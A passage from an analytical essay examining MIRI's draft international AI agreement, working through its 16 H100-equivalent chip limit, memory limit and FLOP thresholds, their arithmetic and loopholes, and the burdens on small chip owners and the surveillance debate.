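| NVIDIA RTX 4090 (gaming) | 0.33 | 24 GB | 47 | 53 | 47 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5060 (gaming) | 0.08 | 8 GB | 206 | 160 | 160 |

The familiar figure of 16 is therefore misleading for most recent data-centre chips. A laboratory could keep two eight-chip H100 servers, but only one eight-chip H200 server. It could not keep even one eight-chip MI325X server, because its memory alone puts it over the limit. The amendment also mostly corrects the problem with the H20, cutting the number someone could keep from 106 to 13.

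Article II contains the new definition, but Article V still describes exempt chips as those with a capacity below 16 H100-equivalents, a unit that Article II defines only in terms of speed. An owner whose chips exceed the memory limit but not the speed limit could cite Article V to argue that the holding is exempt. The full definition ought to prevail, but courts should not have to work that out.

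### Trying the definition on real hardware

Two eight-H100 servers have 16 H100-equivalents and 1,280 GB of memory, exactly the most that the definition exempts. Under a strict count, a laboratory that also has a desktop computer with a gaming card exceeds both limits. Almost any group able to run two such servers will own a few computers like that.

Eight Blackwell B200 chips, the number in a standard server, do 18 PFLOP/s, which is over the speed limit of about 15.8. Seven do 15.75 PFLOP/s, just under that limit, but their 1,344 GB of memory is over the memory limit. Six do 13.5 PFLOP/s with 1,152 GB and are exempt. Whether seven chips are exempt depends on how an inspector counts memory. NVIDIA lists 1,440 GB for its eight-chip DGX B200 server, which is 180 GB per chip instead of 192. At 180 GB each, seven chips have 1,260 GB, and their owner would not have to register them. An agreement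 needs to specify whether its limit applies to the memory built into a chip or the memory that software can use.

Some new hardware comes only in units far above the limit. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, one of MIRI's examples of a covered cluster, is a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips with about 180 H100-equivalents, 11 times the limit. Another of MIRI's examples, a pod of 32 TPU v6e chips, has about 30 H100-equivalents.

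A room can hold many gaming PCs before it reaches the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 16 H100s equal roughly 48 to 160 PCs. Manufacturers' specifications give a similar range. A games club with 40 RTX 4090 cards has about 13 H100-equivalents and 960 GB of memory, so it is exempt. With 50 cards, it would have nearly 17 H100-equivalents and would count as a covered cluster. An internet café with 170 of the cheaper RTX 5060 cards would stay under the speed limit but exceed the memory limit, with 1,360 GB.

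The rating of a gaming card is open to dispute because NVIDIA gives two 16-bit speeds for the RTX 4090, about 330 and 165 trillion operations per second, depending on how precisely the chip adds up its results. At the lower speed, the club could have 95 cards before reaching the speed limit. The memory limit would still hold it to 53 cards, so the dispute matters much less than it did before April 2026.

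A hospital company with one eight-H100 server in each of ten cities has 80 chips, five times the limit. If the hospitals use the servers separately and have ordinary office internet connections, each server is an exempt holding. If the company trains a single model on all ten, it has a covered cluster, however slow the links are. Much everyday use falls between these cases. For example, each server might run the same medical chatbot, with software sending each question to the least busy one. No two servers work on the same question, but the company has networked them to provide one service. Scher and colleagues do not explain whether that counts as performing workloads together.

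### A site, an owner or a network

Scher and colleagues combine a limit on sites with a limit on networks, and their definition doesn't mention ownership. If the limit applied to owners, the company in the hospital example would plainly be over it. The wording can also be read in other ways. "Any set of AI chips" doesn't specify a location, so taken literally it could include every chip that one company owns, or every chip in a country. The drafters cannot mean this, because it would leave no small holdings to exempt.

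A limit per site is the easiest to inspect, but it can combine the chips of unconnected owners. MIRI's example of three servers "residing in the same building" implies that a building is one place. An apartment block where 50 residents own RTX 4090s would then be a covered cluster, though none of them has broken any rule or knows how many cards the neighbours have. In some cases, a building is also too small a unit. Epoch AI treats a continuous campus as one location in its database of large computing clusters, so a university with one eight-H100 server in each of three neighbouring buildings would have 24 chips in one place. Under MIRI's definition, whether those chips count together could depend on the speed of the cables between the buildings.

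Applying the limit to owners would solve the apartment-block problem but create others. Companies can own chips through subsidiaries, and many users rent their chips. Three unrelated firms could each keep one eight-H100 server in the same commercial data centre, where connecting the servers might take an afternoon. A sensible compromise would count all chips in a commercial data centre together, whoever owns them, and elsewhere count together only chips controlled by the same household or organisation. The agreement would also need to specify who must register a shared cluster, since a building's operator may not know what its tenants own.

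Engineers could settle some of these questions in hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes chips grouped into a fixed pod, with fast links inside it and very slow links to the outside. Inspectors could then treat the pod as the holding, and the owner could not enlarge it by adding a cable. A more flexible version would put an adjustable cap on the number of chips that can connect. Neither idea helps with chips people already own, which were built to connect freely.

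### When a gaming chip is an AI chip

All the figures for gaming PCs assume that their graphics cards count as AI chips. MIRI's definition of an AI chip begins with circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", which would exclude a gaming card, but then lists GPUs as an example, which would include one. The list also includes NPUs, the small AI processors in many new phones and laptops. The draft leaves a more exact definition to an annex that nobody has written.

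They count repurposed hardware and look at combined speed instead of the type of chip, which suggests a broad reading. On this reading, a gaming card is always an AI chip but almost never matters, because few people have enough of them in one place. This works for someone with two cards at home but less well for a retailer, since a warehouse with 200 boxed RTX 5090s has about 85 H100-equivalents.

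The memory limit raises the same problem because the agreement does not define accelerator memory. In announcing the change, MIRI referred to high-bandwidth memory, a costly type found mainly in data-centre chips. Gaming cards use a different type, so their memory would not count under that description. It would count under the agreement's broader wording, and so might the memory that some desktop computers share between their main and graphics processors. Apple sold a version of its 2025 Mac Studio with 512 GB of shared memory. If shared memory counts, a film studio with three of them would have 1,536 GB and exceed the limit, though their combined speed is a small fraction of 16 H100-equivalents.

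Ignoring every chip below a certain speed would not separate consumer hardware from data-centre chips. Measured by TPP, an RTX 4090 is more than twice as fast as an H20, so a minimum high enough to exclude the gaming card would also exclude the data-centre chip. US export controls partly avoid this problem by using a test of whether the maker designed or marketed a chip for data centres. That test would exempt games clubs and film studios, but also a warehouse full of gaming cards bought for AI, and it would give chipmakers a reason to change how they describe their products.

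*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes building treaty controls into chips, leaves negotiators to decide what makes a chip relevant to AI, whether to exempt consumer GPUs and what counts as a data centre. It argues that the answers depend on the aims of the agreement and the technology available at the time. For a limit on secret training, the most workable rule is probably to exempt consumer chips in ordinary use but count them once someone gathers them for AI work. Inspectors would then have to judge whether a collection of consumer GPUs is meant for AI work.

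## Deriving the number from training time

Drafters who have chosen a maximum size for training runs can calculate a hardware limit from it. They need to know how fast a chip works and its utilisation, the share of that speed that a real training run achieves. They also have to decide how long an illegal run on unmonitored chips should take at the least. The formula is the multiplication that links chips to total operations, turned round:

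number of chips = banned operations ÷ (speed per chip × utilisation × time allowed)

Scher and colleagues assume that a secret developer would train in 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 does about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed. They put utilisation at 50 percent. Their draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, which they call the Strict Threshold. If a run of that size must take at least two years (6.3 × 10^7 seconds), the formula gives:

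10^24 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 6.3 × 10^7) ≈ 16 chips

Scher and colleagues work in reverse, from 16 chips to the training time. Sixteen H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold above which a run needs approval, and two years to reach the level at which training is banned. The paper describes its assumptions as "realistic but optimistic". These assumptions are optimistic about what a secret developer could achieve, so the estimate is cautious from an inspector's point of view.

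The table applies the same assumptions to other numbers of chips. The last column uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training runs of 2025.

| H100s | 10^22 FLOP (needs approval) | 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | 10^24 FLOP (training ban) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | 16,000 years |
| 8 | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years | 2,000 years |
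| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 64 | 44 hours | 18 days | 6 months | 250 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months | 160 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 16 years |

Doubling the number of chips halves the training time, so the arithmetic alone cannot justify a limit of 16 chips. That limit also depends on a judgment that two years is long enough and six months is too short.

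### MIRI's criteria for 16

If Anyone Builds It published four criteria for the limit with its draft treaty in September 2025, and Scher and colleagues repeated them almost word for word:

- The limit should fit the training thresholds. An owner of 16 H100s could easily reach the point where a run needs approval, but would find it "somewhat impractical" to reach the ban.
- The training that people can do on exempt chips in a realistic time should carry little risk, provided that the agreement also bans research into better methods.
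- Hobbyists and consumers should hardly notice the limit, and nobody should cross it by accident.
- Inspectors should have some chance of finding holdings above the limit, which gets harder as the limit falls.

The fit with the training thresholds and the claim about low risk are both technical reasons to keep the limit low. The fit can be checked by calculation, but the claim about risk is a judgement that nobody can yet check this way. The effect on ordinary owners and the difficulty of searching are practical reasons not to set the limit lower still. Scher and colleagues say the difficulty of searching partly decided the figure. They add that the limit might have to fall to eight, which would double the time needed to reach the training ban's threshold from two years to four. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed eight in their book without a calculation like this.

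These criteria support a low number without singling out 16. A limit of 12 or 20 would meet them about as well.

### Why the ban is at 10^24

Any error in the training ban's threshold carries over into the chip limit. If dangerous training starts at a tenth of the banned size, the safe number of chips is also a tenth of the limit.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the reasons for the ban. MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe, and grants that setting the ban's threshold too low would waste a huge amount of value. But nobody knows how much computation is needed to train a superintelligence, or an AI system that could do AI research by itself. Developers use formulas called scaling laws to predict how much a model's errors in guessing text will shrink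 with more training, but it is hard to infer from a lower error rate what the model can do. Scaling laws also assume fixed methods and fixed data, and both were improving quickly when MIRI wrote.

MIRI therefore started from existing models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. The limit of 10^24 is slightly below that figure. Two other strong open models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had already made between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. MIRI estimates that about 30 of those were above 10^25 FLOP, the first being GPT-4.

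Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for a limit below what states already possess. Its limits on warships forced the parties to scrap dozens of them. MIRI's main reason for setting the limit below the frontier is uncertainty about how close the danger is. AI companies had begun saying that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and MIRI thought it plausible that AI could carry out frontier research within a couple of years. MIRI compares the situation to that of a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far away, and who ought to brake.

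The ban also has to allow for progress made before the agreement takes effect, which MIRI imagined happening one or two years after publication. By then, developers would get a more capable model from the same 10^24 operations. MIRI calls this threshold "a gamble" that this much computation, with the methods and data available at that point, is not enough to train a superintelligence.

A government with a different aim would choose a different number. If it was worried about job losses, it might want to stop any model from surpassing those already in use, since even small improvements could put people out of work. A government that cared most about catching violators might set the ban at a higher level, because 100,000 chips doing a 10^26 run are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips doing a 10^24 run. MIRI considered this argument and gave it little weight.

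### Why approval starts at 10^22 and post-training stops at 10^23

*Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It's September 2025 draft already contained all three training figures. It would let anyone train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without telling the authorities. Scher and colleagues chose this level partly because reaching it takes a week of continuous computation on 16 H100s, which a hobbyist would not do by accident. They also judged that models trained at this scale with 2025 methods had so far been harmless. The agreement's technical body would learn whether methods were still improving despite the research ban by inspecting runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

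The limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which is further training of an existing model. Under the draft, all training of a model made before the agreement counts as post-training, however long it lasts and whatever its purpose. The limit is lower because most of the work is already done. Developers have published many models that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement could stop people from using these models, but think it could stop people from changing them much. They do not derive the 10^23 figure from a calculation. It is about a thirtieth of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3.

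### The case for 64 chips

A reader of MIRI's announcement objected online that 16 chips was too low. The reader measured the limit against the largest known training runs, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and assumed 16-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilisation:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 6.25 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 1,981 years

No halt would last that long. Runs of this size had not caused a catastrophe, the reader argued, so an agreement could safely leave people enough chips for somewhat smaller ones. The reader suggested that reaching the frontier should take about 50 years (1.58 × 10^9 seconds), and allowed for methods becoming ten times as efficient, which cuts the run to 5 × 10^25 FLOP:

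5 × 10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 0.5 × 1.58 × 10^9) ≈ 64 chips

Aaron Scher, first author of MIRI's report, replied that the two sides mostly disagreed about how large a training run to prevent. He also pointed out that developers now train in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed. With that correction alone, the reader's 1,981 years fall to about 1,000 and the 64 chips to 32.

The two calculations use the same formula, and three differences in what goes into it account for the whole gap. The reader's run is 50 times as large as MIRI's, the reader wants it to take 25 times as long, and the reader's chips work at half the speed:

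16 × 50 ÷ 25 × 2 = 64

Scher is right that the size of the run matters most, but his reply leaves out how much stricter the reader is than MIRI about time. If a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP had to take at least two years, as MIRI requires for its own ban, the formula would allow 800 chips. If a run large enough to break MIRI's ban had to take at least 50 years, the formula would allow less than one chip.

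The reader's best point is that much larger runs have done no catastrophic harm. This is evidence that 10^24 FLOP is safe with the methods of 2025, but it is weaker evidence about later methods, for which the reader leaves little margin. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, methods improve tenfold in about two years, though a ban on research might slow this. MIRI's ban starts at a threshold 500 times smaller than the largest runs, which leaves far more room for improvement. Someone who thought MIRI too cautious could choose a threshold in between. For example, a ban at 10^25 FLOP, where the EU's extra duties begin, would allow 160 chips under MIRI's other assumptions.

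Another commenter thought it possible that someone could build superintelligence with only 10^20 FLOP. One H100 could do that much computation in about 28 hours, and 16 could do it in less than two. The commenter concluded that a plan should not depend on enforcing a limit so low. That seems right, because a limit on chips is useful only if dangerous training needs far more computation than a single chip can do in a few months.

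### Changing the assumptions

Even with the ban fixed at 10^24 FLOP, the chip limit depends heavily on the other inputs. The table gives the largest number of H100s that would need at least the stated time to reach 10^24 FLOP.

| Arithmetic and utilisation | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, 50% | 64 | 32 | 16 | 6 |
| 8-bit, 30% | 106 | 53 | 26 | 10 |
| 16-bit, 50% | 128 | 64 | 32 | 12 |
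| 16-bit, 30% | 213 | 106 | 53 | 21 |

A drafter could therefore defend any limit from six chips to more than 200 without disputing what size of training run is dangerous. Utilisation makes the least difference, because even a skilled team is unlikely to do much better than 50 percent, and lower utilisation only makes the limit safer.

Precision matters more, and the draft's two limits treat it differently. The limit on chips uses TPP, which adjusts for the bit length of the numbers, but the limit on training has no such adjustment. Scher and colleagues count either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit or 4-bit operation counts as a full one. An owner who switches to shorter numbers therefore reaches the training ban sooner on the same permitted hardware.

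An owner may keep four of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips, which are built for 4-bit work and together do about 6 × 10^16 operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic. At 50 percent utilisation, they would reach 10^24 operations in just under 13 months instead of two years. The shorter time matters only if developers can train large models well with 4-bit numbers. If they can, drafters who want to keep the two-year margin will have to lower the chip limit or count low-precision operations at less than full value.

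The time allowed for training is the input with the weakest basis. MIRI says that a run of 730 days would be "unprecedentedly long and might be detected", which is a reason to prefer two years to two months. But Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last for decades if necessary, long enough for a patient owner to finish several runs of this size. Preventing anyone from finishing one within 20 years would require a limit of a single H100. A limit based on two years therefore only delays such a run, and it protects very little if nobody is trying to detect the run.

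### How risky small-scale training is

Scher and colleagues write that allowing the training someone could realistically complete on 16 H100s "probably poses minimal risk", because models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have been harmless so far. But 16 chips reach that amount in about a week. They can do about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days and 5 × 10^23 in a year, which is half the banned amount. The fact that much smaller models have been harmless is not good evidence that models trained with that much compute would be.

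An owner who trained a model with more than 10^22 FLOP without approval would break the agreement, but a holding of the permitted size would be large enough to do it. This weakens one of MIRI's safeguards. Runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so that nobody could apply new discoveries to a large run. MIRI therefore describes a further gamble, that any methods discovered illegally would not be enough to produce superintelligence with 10^22 FLOP. But inspectors can enforce that limit only at monitored sites, and someone with a new method could use 12 times as much compute by training for three months on 16 unmonitored chips. MIRI recognises that unmonitored chips would still be a problem, though it is mainly concerned with large secret clusters.

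A better argument for the premise than the record of small models is that, with the methods of 2025, a run of less than 10^24 FLOP would probably produce a model weaker than several that anyone can download free. A secret developer who spent a year on such a run would end up with a weaker model than she could have downloaded at the start. Memory is a further obstacle, because training a model takes several times as much memory as running it, and a frontier model would not fit on 16 H100s during training. The premise is therefore fairly safe if the developer trains a new model from scratch with known methods, but much less safe if she has a better method or starts from an existing model.

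### The gap for post-training

The two-year margin does not apply to training that starts from an existing model, which is the obvious course for anyone with few chips. Sixteen H100s would take about 73 days to perform 10^23 FLOP, the threshold at which post-training is banned. An owner could therefore download a strong open model, train it on new material, and reach the threshold before the first 90-day update of the chip register was due.

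The formula shows how hard this gap would be to close:

10^23 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 6.3 × 10^7) ≈ 1.6 chips

Halving the limit to eight H100s, the fallback that Scher and colleagues mention, would only lengthen the training time from 73 days to 146. A two-year margin for post-training would need a limit of 1.6 H100-equivalents, or one whole H100. A desktop computer with five RTX 4090 gaming cards would exceed 1.6 H100-equivalents by TPP.

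Whether the gap matters depends on how much a model can gain from 10^23 FLOP of further training, which is poorly understood. MIRI lists the effect of post-training on capability among the main uncertainties of FLOP-based limits. Scher and colleagues also warn that a future method that makes much better use of post-training could endanger the agreement with little warning. With current methods, ten weeks on 16 chips is probably enough to specialise a model in one field or remove its safety training. It would be surprising if that much training could turn an ordinary model into one that could automate AI research.

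An owner could also get round the ban by splitting training into several runs, because the ban applies to each post-training run and does not specify whether successive runs on the same model add up. The owner could stop at 9 × 10^22 FLOP, save the model, and call the next ten weeks of training a new run. Negotiators could fix this by counting all the training a model has had since the agreement took effect, although inspectors would struggle to establish that total for a model trained on unmonitored chips.

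### Running existing models on exempt chips

MIRI's proposal would let owners of exempt chips run any existing model whose files they can get, even one that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues judge that the models of 2025 are not yet dangerous enough to restrict, and they also expect that controls on running models would have to be more invasive than controls on training.

Memory determines which models fit on a permitted holding. A model's size in bytes is its number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. MIRI's memory limit of 1,280 GB fits about 1.28 trillion parameters at 8 bits each, or 2.56 trillion at 4 bits, though a little less in practice because a running model also needs working memory. Owners commonly reduce the number of bits per parameter, which lowers the model's quality somewhat.

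| Open model | Parameters | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Fits in 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI, 2025) | About 120 billion | 120 GB | 60 GB | Yes |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines, July 2026) | 975 billion | 975 GB | 488 GB | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 (Alibaba, previewed July 2026) | 2.4 trillion | 2,400 GB | 1,200 GB | Barely, at 4 bits |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, July 2026) | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | No |

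The smallest of these took about five times the banned amount of computation to train, but at 4 bits it fits in the memory of one H100. At the other end, Kimi K3 is too large by about 120 GB. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), it was the largest open model in the world when Moonshot, its Beijing developer, released it in July. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) identifies its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, as the largest, so that model does not fit either.

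The memory limit makes Kimi K3 harder to run, although MIRI did not design it for that purpose. The old limit counted only speed, so an owner could have kept 16 H200s with 2,256 GB of memory, which would easily have held Kimi K3 at 4 bits. An owner could still get around the memory limit by storing each parameter in 3 bits, which shrinks Kimi K3 to 1,050 GB but further reduces its quality. She could also keep part of the model in a computer's ordinary memory, which the limit does not count, and accept slower answers.

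The open models are not far behind the best closed ones, whose developers do not release the files. Xinhua reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in overall intelligence in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI found that the most capable open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is somewhat wider for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October, when the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The Semafor article also notes that users can remove an open model's guardrails.

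Other proposals have made the same choice as MIRI. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that Plan A, a 2026 proposal for a US-China deal, would stop companies from training new open models after 2030 but would not search for existing ones. The essay, published in July 2026, estimates that open models could match Claude Fable and Claude Mythos within six to 12 months. The US government had temporarily banned Fable for fear that hackers and terrorists would use it, and Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public, but neither restriction is possible for a model that anyone can download.

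MIRI did not intend its limit to prevent that kind of misuse, and it would not. MIRI is concerned about models that could speed up the creation of superintelligence. Each month that an agreement is delayed adds stronger models that 16 chips can run, and the training-time formula does not account for them. If one of these models could automate AI research, the relevant number would be how many chips are needed to run a copy. A model the size of gpt-oss-120B needs one.

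## Effects on small legitimate users

A size limit meant to stop secret training would also bind small users who have no interest in frontier models. Scher and colleagues write that very few individuals own more than 16 H100s, and they cite this as a reason to set the limit there. They support the claim with the price of 16 chips, about $500,000 in 2025, but cite no survey of owners.

### Who owns that many chips

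The claim is almost certainly true of private individuals. Even someone who could afford the chips would struggle to power them at home. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 16 of them draw 11.2 kilowatts before cooling. An ordinary American household circuit supplies about 1.8 kilowatts.

But the claim covers only individuals and H100s, while the limit also applies to organisations and other AI chips. MIRI's comparison with a well-funded university laboratory implies that some laboratories are already at the limit. A laboratory at the limit that replaced its H100s with the same number of newer chips would be well over it.

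If the final definition of an AI chip includes gaming cards, firms that use them could exceed the limit without doing any AI work. A rendering studio with six machines of eight RTX 4090 cards each would have 48 cards, one over the limit, and a large gaming café could also exceed it. A hospital with a single eight-chip H100 server would be at half the limit. Start-ups that rent their computing would have nothing to register, but inspectors would monitor the data centre they rent from.

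Most covered owners would probably be small. Scher and colleagues assume that the sizes of AI clusters follow a Pareto distribution, in which small clusters greatly outnumber large ones, and they fitted it to data on AI supercomputers. Under such a distribution:

clusters above 16 chips ÷ clusters above 100 chips = (100 ÷ 16)^a

The exponent *a* sets how quickly clusters become rarer as they get larger. If *a* were 1, there would be 6.25 clusters above the limit for every one above 100 chips, so 84 percent of covered clusters would have 100 chips or fewer. The real share is uncertain, because a curve fitted to supercomputers may not describe university clusters.

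Scher and colleagues want authorities to collect several years of sales records from chipmakers and from server companies such as Dell and Lenovo, and they expect records of academic purchases to be easy to get. Before agreeing to a number, a government could use the same records to estimate how many owners a limit of 16 would affect, and how many fewer a limit of 32 or 64 would.

### What a covered owner would have to do

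Article V requires owners above the limit to declare their chips and get permission to sell them, among other duties. For a small owner, the heaviest duty is likely to be relocating the chips. In their notes on the article, Scher and colleagues write only that small clusters may have to move, but their detailed plan would relocate all clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents.

The deadline is also unclear. Article V gives governments 120 days to bring every covered cluster into a declared facility, while the plan allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Two years is more realistic, since authorities would first have to find these clusters and make room for them elsewhere.

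Scher and colleagues do not consider relocation too onerous, because cloud customers already use distant machines. This reasoning holds for a research group that submits long jobs and waits for the results, but not for a gaming café, whose computers have to be where the customers sit. A café above the limit would have to get rid of some cards or close, unless negotiators exempted it.

Owners would keep their property rights in relocated chips and could still use them for permitted work. Governments could also buy the chips, subsidise electricity for owners who agreed to move them, or pay a reduced price for broken ones. The plan suggests these measures, but the agreement's articles do not require them. Even an owner who sold at the market price would probably take a loss. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price of computing speed falls 30 percent a year. At that rate, chips bought for $500,000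 would be worth about $245,000 two years later.

Owners below the limit would still face some paperwork, because governments would try to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. A draft US rule on chip exports shows how such checks can spread. It eased the conditions for small purchases and required prior approval for projects with more than 1,000 chips, but Fudan University argued that it would still draw small buyers around the world into American regulation and that companies servicing the chips could face penalties. The US Commerce Department withdrew what was apparently the same rule in March 2026, according to Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026).

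### Exemptions for medicine and other uses

The technical body could make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety tests and other work that its director considers safe. It could allow such projects to train above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or presume approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

These exceptions relax the limits on training but not the duty to declare chips. A hospital with 24 H100s would have to declare them even if it used them only to look for tumours in scans. It might never need the exception for training, because 24 H100s would have to run continuously for almost five days to reach 10^22 FLOP.

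Exempting medical or rendering work from registration would help small owners much more. But inspectors would then need a way to check that the owner did nothing else with the chips, which would bring back most of the monitoring. Article VII partly solves this by allowing lighter checks on clusters that are unlikely to do AI work. Scher and colleagues mainly discuss this for militaries and intelligence agencies, but a rendering studio would fit the description just as well.

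### A department with four servers

A university department with four eight-chip H100 servers in one machine room would have 32 chips, twice the limit. Those chips would have cost about $1 million in 2025.

The department could not avoid registration by moving two servers to another building, because Article V forbids splitting a covered cluster to escape monitoring. Another department with the same hardware would probably be exempt if it had always kept two servers in each of two distant buildings, with slow links between them and separate work at each site. Selling two servers might not help either, because Article V, read strictly, forbids any reassignment of chips that would take a covered cluster below the limit, even if the buyer is a monitored data centre. A sale to such a buyer would do no harm, and negotiators should allow it.

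After a university registered its AI chips, the servers containing them would move to a monitored site, perhaps a national supercomputing centre, and researchers would log in remotely. They could not use the servers during the move, and anyone who had connected a server directly to a robot or a microscope would need another arrangement.

Much of the department's everyday work could continue. Under MIRI's assumptions about speed and utilisation, all 32 chips would take 3.7 days to reach 10^22 FLOP. Training jobs below that level would need no approval, although inspectors would monitor the chips. A two-week run on the whole cluster would be well above that level, and to get approval the university would have to show the technical body its code and data.

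Repairs would become slower. If a chip failed under warranty, returning it to the manufacturer would count as a transfer, which requires 14 days' notice and approval. If the manufacturer then scrapped it, the technical body would have to certify its destruction. A department with 32 chips would rarely have to return one, but it would face the same procedure as a company with 100,000 chips, with far fewer staff to handle it.

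Cheap electricity would give the department only a small incentive to move the 32 chips. At full power they use about 196,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs roughly $20,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The department would care more about who paid for the move and for space in the new building, and the drafters have not settled who would pay.

### The argument over eight chips

Public debate has mostly focused on the lower figure of eight chips in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Some readers took this as a ban on owning more than eight GPUs, which would worry anyone who thinks of a GPU as a gaming PC part. In an online discussion, a defender of the book called this reading a straw man because the book proposes eight chips as the point where international monitoring begins, but granted that the phrase "more than eight GPUs" could mislead people who have consumer hardware in mind.

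*But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes more directly that something would be lost if the law stopped individuals from owning more than eight unmonitored H100s. It adds that its authors take no joy in proposing the limit.

Under MIRI's draft agreement, a hobbyist with 17 H100 chips would probably have to move them to a monitored facility. The hobbyist would still own the chips and could use them over the internet, but could not keep them at home. For people who want a machine under their own control, this is close to a ban.

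The book's online material described H100s as typically tens to thousands of times better at AI work than standard computers, by which it meant consumer central processors. Critics objected to this comparison because most of a laptop's computing power is in its graphics processor, and owners of gaming cards would reach the limit first.

One co-author defended the comparison with ordinary computers as a guide to what a treaty would cost, arguing that banning the best gaming cards would be tolerable but banning laptops would be extremely costly or impossible. The co-author guessed that an H100 is 3 to 300 times better than most laptops at AI tasks, but knew of no good study covering a wide range of machines. The co-author thought the H100 was probably less than ten times better than the best consumer cards. Some desktop cards sold for AI work come within a factor of three of the H100, and the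 co-author expected a treaty to control them.

The critics were right, and their correction puts small owners much closer to the limit. If one H100 matched 1,000 home computers, the limit of eight H100s would equal 8,000 home computers. But one H100 matches three gaming cards, so the limit equals 24 cards. Very few people own that many, so the limit would still not affect ordinary computer owners, but a small studio or a games club could reach it.

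Another participant thought that memory mattered more than speed, because an H100 has 80 GB of memory and an RTX 5080 gaming card has 16 GB, but later accepted that the H100 also has large advantages in low-precision arithmetic and in how fast it moves data. MIRI's current definition counts both memory and speed.

### Surveillance

Many people object more to how governments would enforce the limit than to the limit itself. The fullest public debate concerns Plan A, the US-China deal in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Several critics called its chip rules Orwellian. An Astral Codex Ten essay replied that they resemble the American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register with the government and accept inspections. The essay estimates that Plan A would move the chip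 industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to about the 95th, with little effect on anyone else.

The essay also points to rules the Trump administration introduced in January 2026, which require AI chipmakers to check who their customers are and how well those customers protect the chips from theft. Few people noticed the rules, and the essay's author knew of no critic of Plan A who had objected to them.

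This reply works less well for a limit of 16 chips. Plan A deals mainly with chip factories, large buyers and data centres, while MIRI's limit would apply to individual university departments. The essay acknowledges that the rules on medicines are extremely burdensome for doctors and patients, who face extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. Small chip owners would be in a similar position to those patients.

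MIRI's enforcement plan also includes more intrusive methods, such as having police pose as buyers or sellers of chips and having officials interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could misuse parts of the agreement for authoritarian ends, but argue that the present course is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest keeping the new powers narrow, sharing control among several countries and making enforcement transparent.

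Their reply is persuasive only to readers who think superintelligence is a realistic prospect. Even for those readers, it justifies having an agreement but doesn't show that the agreement needs every intrusive power it contains. The suggested safeguards would be more reassuring if the articles required them.

One opponent argued online that an authority policing AI would have to be more invasive than nuclear inspectors, because data centres are smaller than nuclear plants. The exemption for small holdings is the best answer to this objection because it keeps inspectors away from nearly all homes and offices, though it becomes weaker as the limit falls.

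Better technology may not remove the conflict between chip controls and privacy. A specialist who had advised the US government on AI chip export controls spent months looking for a method to block only the most dangerous uses of chips while protecting almost everyone else's privacy. The specialist concluded that there probably was none, but still thought some controls were justified. If no such method exists, some users will lose privacy under any enforceable agreement, but a size limit confines that loss to owners of larger clusters.

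### Independent research and confidential data

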